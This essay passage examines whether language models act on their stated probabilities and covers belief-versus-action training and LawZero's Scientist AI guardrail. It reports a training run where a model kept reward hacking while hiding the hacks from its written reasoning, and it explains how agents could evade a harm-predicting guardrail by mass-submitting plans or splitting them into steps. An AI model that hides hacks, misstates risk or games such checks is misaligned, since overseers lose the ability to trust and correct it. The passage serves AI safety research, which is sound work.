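$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. A higher belief must therefore make "yes" more likely, and a large $\beta$ means that the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" at some threshold. If the answers had nothing to do with one another, no choice of $z$ would predict them.

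For the most capable models, the belief inferred from some answers ranked cases correctly on the others 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined, with over 90% of their predictive power above chance in the best models.

The strongest model also came closest to following instructions about when to act. An instruction to act above a 10% probability should produce the same choices as a bet that wins nine points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to act on the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this effect, which suggests that some of the wrong-sided bets in the 2025 experiment came from how weaker models respond to betting.

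Part of the remaining gap depends on the conversation in which the overseer asks for the probability. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times before stating a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from the line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A probability stated in a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the belief behind an action in a different conversation. An overseer would do better to ask the copy that is about to act, after it has reasoned about the case.

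*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found agreement outside these artificial choices as well. When models searched for good options in biochemical data, their stated beliefs correlated well with what they selected.

These studies show that the best models' stated probabilities forecast their actions fairly well, but not that the actions depend on them. A thermometer in the next room can likewise forecast when a thermostat will switch on without controlling it. The decisions tested were also simple, since each depended on one uncertain fact that the researchers had already put into words. An agent working for a day makes thousands of choices, and nobody has listed the important uncertainties behind them.

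### Training the actions without the beliefs

If developers train a model only to act well, its stated probabilities may not improve along with its actions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated errors in a model's stated beliefs from errors in how it acts on them. Let $L(a)$ be the true expected cost of action $a$. If $a^*$ is the best action, $a^{p}$ is the action that the model's stated probability implies and $\hat a$ is the action it takes, then

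$$L(\hat a) - L(a^*) = \underbrace{L(a^{p}) - L(a^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a) - L(a^{p})}_{\text{action residual}}.$$

Suppose a needless hail warning carries a loss of 3 and an unannounced hailstorm a loss of 7, so a forecaster should issue a warning whenever the probability of hail exceeds 30%. The true probability is 40%. A model states 20%, which implies staying silent, but issues the warning anyway. The warning has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and silence would have had an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0 and the action residual is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1.0, so the total is zero. Someone who graded only the warnings would find no error, even though the stated probability was wrong and the warning didn't follow from it.

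On simple problems, leading 2026 models that could reason first, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors in their beliefs or in acting on them. On harder problems, the models that had done well lost points mostly because their beliefs were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also made many errors in acting on its beliefs. When the researchers gave it the probability and asked only for the best action, it chose wrongly in 10% to 13% of cases. With moderate reasoning, it reliably chose the action that the given probability implied. This is better evidence than a correlation that its actions depend on the probability, because the researchers set the probability.

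Sun and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. When they rewarded only its decisions, the decisions became much better, but its stated probabilities barely improved. The model may have learned to go from evidence to action without using any belief it can report, like the policy that learned to avoid floods by watching the gulls. In a market, a trader might eventually copy that shortcut and correct the price, but a language model has no traders to correct its stated probabilities.

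Rewarding the model only for accurate beliefs improved its beliefs, but improved its decisions much less when the researchers asked for them separately. Splitting the training examples evenly between beliefs and decisions improved both. Another method had the model state a probability first and then rewarded it for acting on that number. This method was among the best when the model could see its stated probability as it acted, but was less effective otherwise. Results with Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar.

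### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This text may leave something out, and no later event would reveal the omission. A credence is easier to check because it answers a question the overseer chose, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward through a shortcut its designers didn't want, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the task. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

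During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the hacking didn't decline. Features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

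In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The mechanism is that when a model can avoid a penalty either by giving up a rewarded shortcut or by not writing about it, it keeps more reward by not writing about it.

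Penalising a model for the probabilities it states could make them less accurate. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever it puts the chance of harm from its own plan above 5%. The model can avoid the penalty by stating 4%, without making the plan any safer. A proper scoring rule would push the stated probability back towards the truth, but only for plans that are carried out and whose results are checked.

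Models also differ in how much they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that Argon can often evade monitoring when it has an incentive to, though doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks.

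### A predictor with a veto

Designers could use a separate system's probabilities to constrain an agent's actions, rather than rely on the agent to act on its own credences. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building such a system, the Scientist AI. It would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and one use would be as a guardrail for agents that people don't fully trust. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block it if the estimate exceeded a published limit.

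Averaging the chance of harm across theories can hide a serious danger. Suppose the predictor gives 99% probability to a theory under which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 1% to a theory under which the chance is 90%. The weighted average is about 1%, so a guardrail with a 2% limit would allow the action.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, therefore proposes judging an action by the most alarming theory that is still plausible. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its probability before any data arrive, and $D$ the data so far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following bound holds for every action $a$, however long the predictor runs:

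$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau:\; P(\tau \mid D)\, \ge\, \delta P(\tau^*)} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau).$$

As in the account of traders who gain wealth by predicting well, each theory can be treated as a trader whose share of the money is its current probability. The true theory can lose money through bad luck, but the chance that its share ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one dollar into a hundred. So if the guardrail considers every theory whose share is above a hundredth of its starting value, it will almost certainly include the true one. In that case, the highest risk estimate among them is at least as high as the true risk.

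Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 10%, and $\delta$ is 1%. The guardrail must then consider every theory with a current probability of 0.1% or more. This includes the alarming theory in the example, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action.

The bound requires the true theory to be on the predictor's list, and the designers must know a minimum for that theory's starting probability. The predictor must also update exactly by Bayes' rule, which a trained network can only approximate, and every theory must include a definition of harm. Even then, someone has to search an enormous list for the worst plausible theory.

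A cautious guardrail can also block harmless actions. If there is little data about an action, some plausible theory will probably predict disaster, and the guardrail will block the action. The agent then never takes it, so its results can't discredit the theory. The pessimist in the 5 and 10 problem kept its money for the same reason. These false alarms may be acceptable here, since the designers would rather lose some useful actions than permit a catastrophe, but a guardrail that blocks nearly everything is of little use.

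### How LawZero hopes to keep the predictor neutral

A veto depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it, and a predictor with its own goals could approve or block actions to serve them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out LawZero's plan for preventing this. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goals, and the range of actions open to a system. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few available actions and no goals.

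The training data for LawZero's predictor would record who said what. A predictor trained on many web pages that say the Earth is flat might repeat the claim. If the data instead record that a particular person wrote it on a particular date, the predictor learns about that person and has to infer the shape of the Earth from all the evidence. LawZero also hopes this will keep the predictor from adopting the aims of the people who wrote the text.

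A further rule, consequence invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what the predictor's answers cause. In decision markets, a forecaster can earn a better score by steering the decision towards a predictable action. A predictor trained under this rule can't learn to do that, because it never receives feedback about the effects of its answers.

One objection is that an accurate predictor must still account for its own influence. If it forecasts a bank run, the forecast may cause one. LawZero's response is to ask only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely a bank run would be if the predictor answered 20%, or some other number. Nobody can observe what would have followed from the answers it didn't give, so this raises the same difficulty as pricing counterfactuals. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such questions accurately is an open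 problem.

Because a system that only states probabilities might not be able to do much science, LawZero adds a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments. The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator evaluates what it produces. It also has to express its causal claims in a form that people can inspect, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect will make any hidden preferences in the estimator easier to find. The Gemini run is a reason for caution, because if training rewards the generator for arguments that pass inspection, it may learn to leave out whatever would fail.

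LawZero responds to the worry that a detached seeker of truth might run dangerous experiments by saying that the Scientist AI would have no drive to run any. If two theories fit the past equally well, it would average their forecasts without trying to settle which is right. This avoids the risks of exploration but leaves some disagreements about dangerous actions unresolved. LawZero describes the project as a work in progress and is testing it one component at a time.

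### What the agent does with the actions that remain

A veto limits what an agent may do without making its choice follow from the predictor's beliefs. Suppose a guardrail vetoes any option with more than a 1% chance of a serious accident, and the predictor puts that chance at 3% on the coastal road, 0.4% on the inland road and 0.2% on the ferry. The guardrail blocks the coastal road. The agent takes the inland road, perhaps because that road is faster or because the agent has learned something that neither estimate reflects. An overseer with all three figures would know which option was forbidden, but couldn't have predicted which of the others the agent would take.

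An agent that wants a forbidden result can also search for a plan that the predictor misjudges. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that submits 5,000 harmful plans will get about five approved. The theoretical bound would withstand this search because it covers every action at once, but a network that approximates the bound might not. The agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look safe. To catch this, the predictor has to estimate the harm from the whole plan, so it must be given, or infer, the steps the agent intends to take next.
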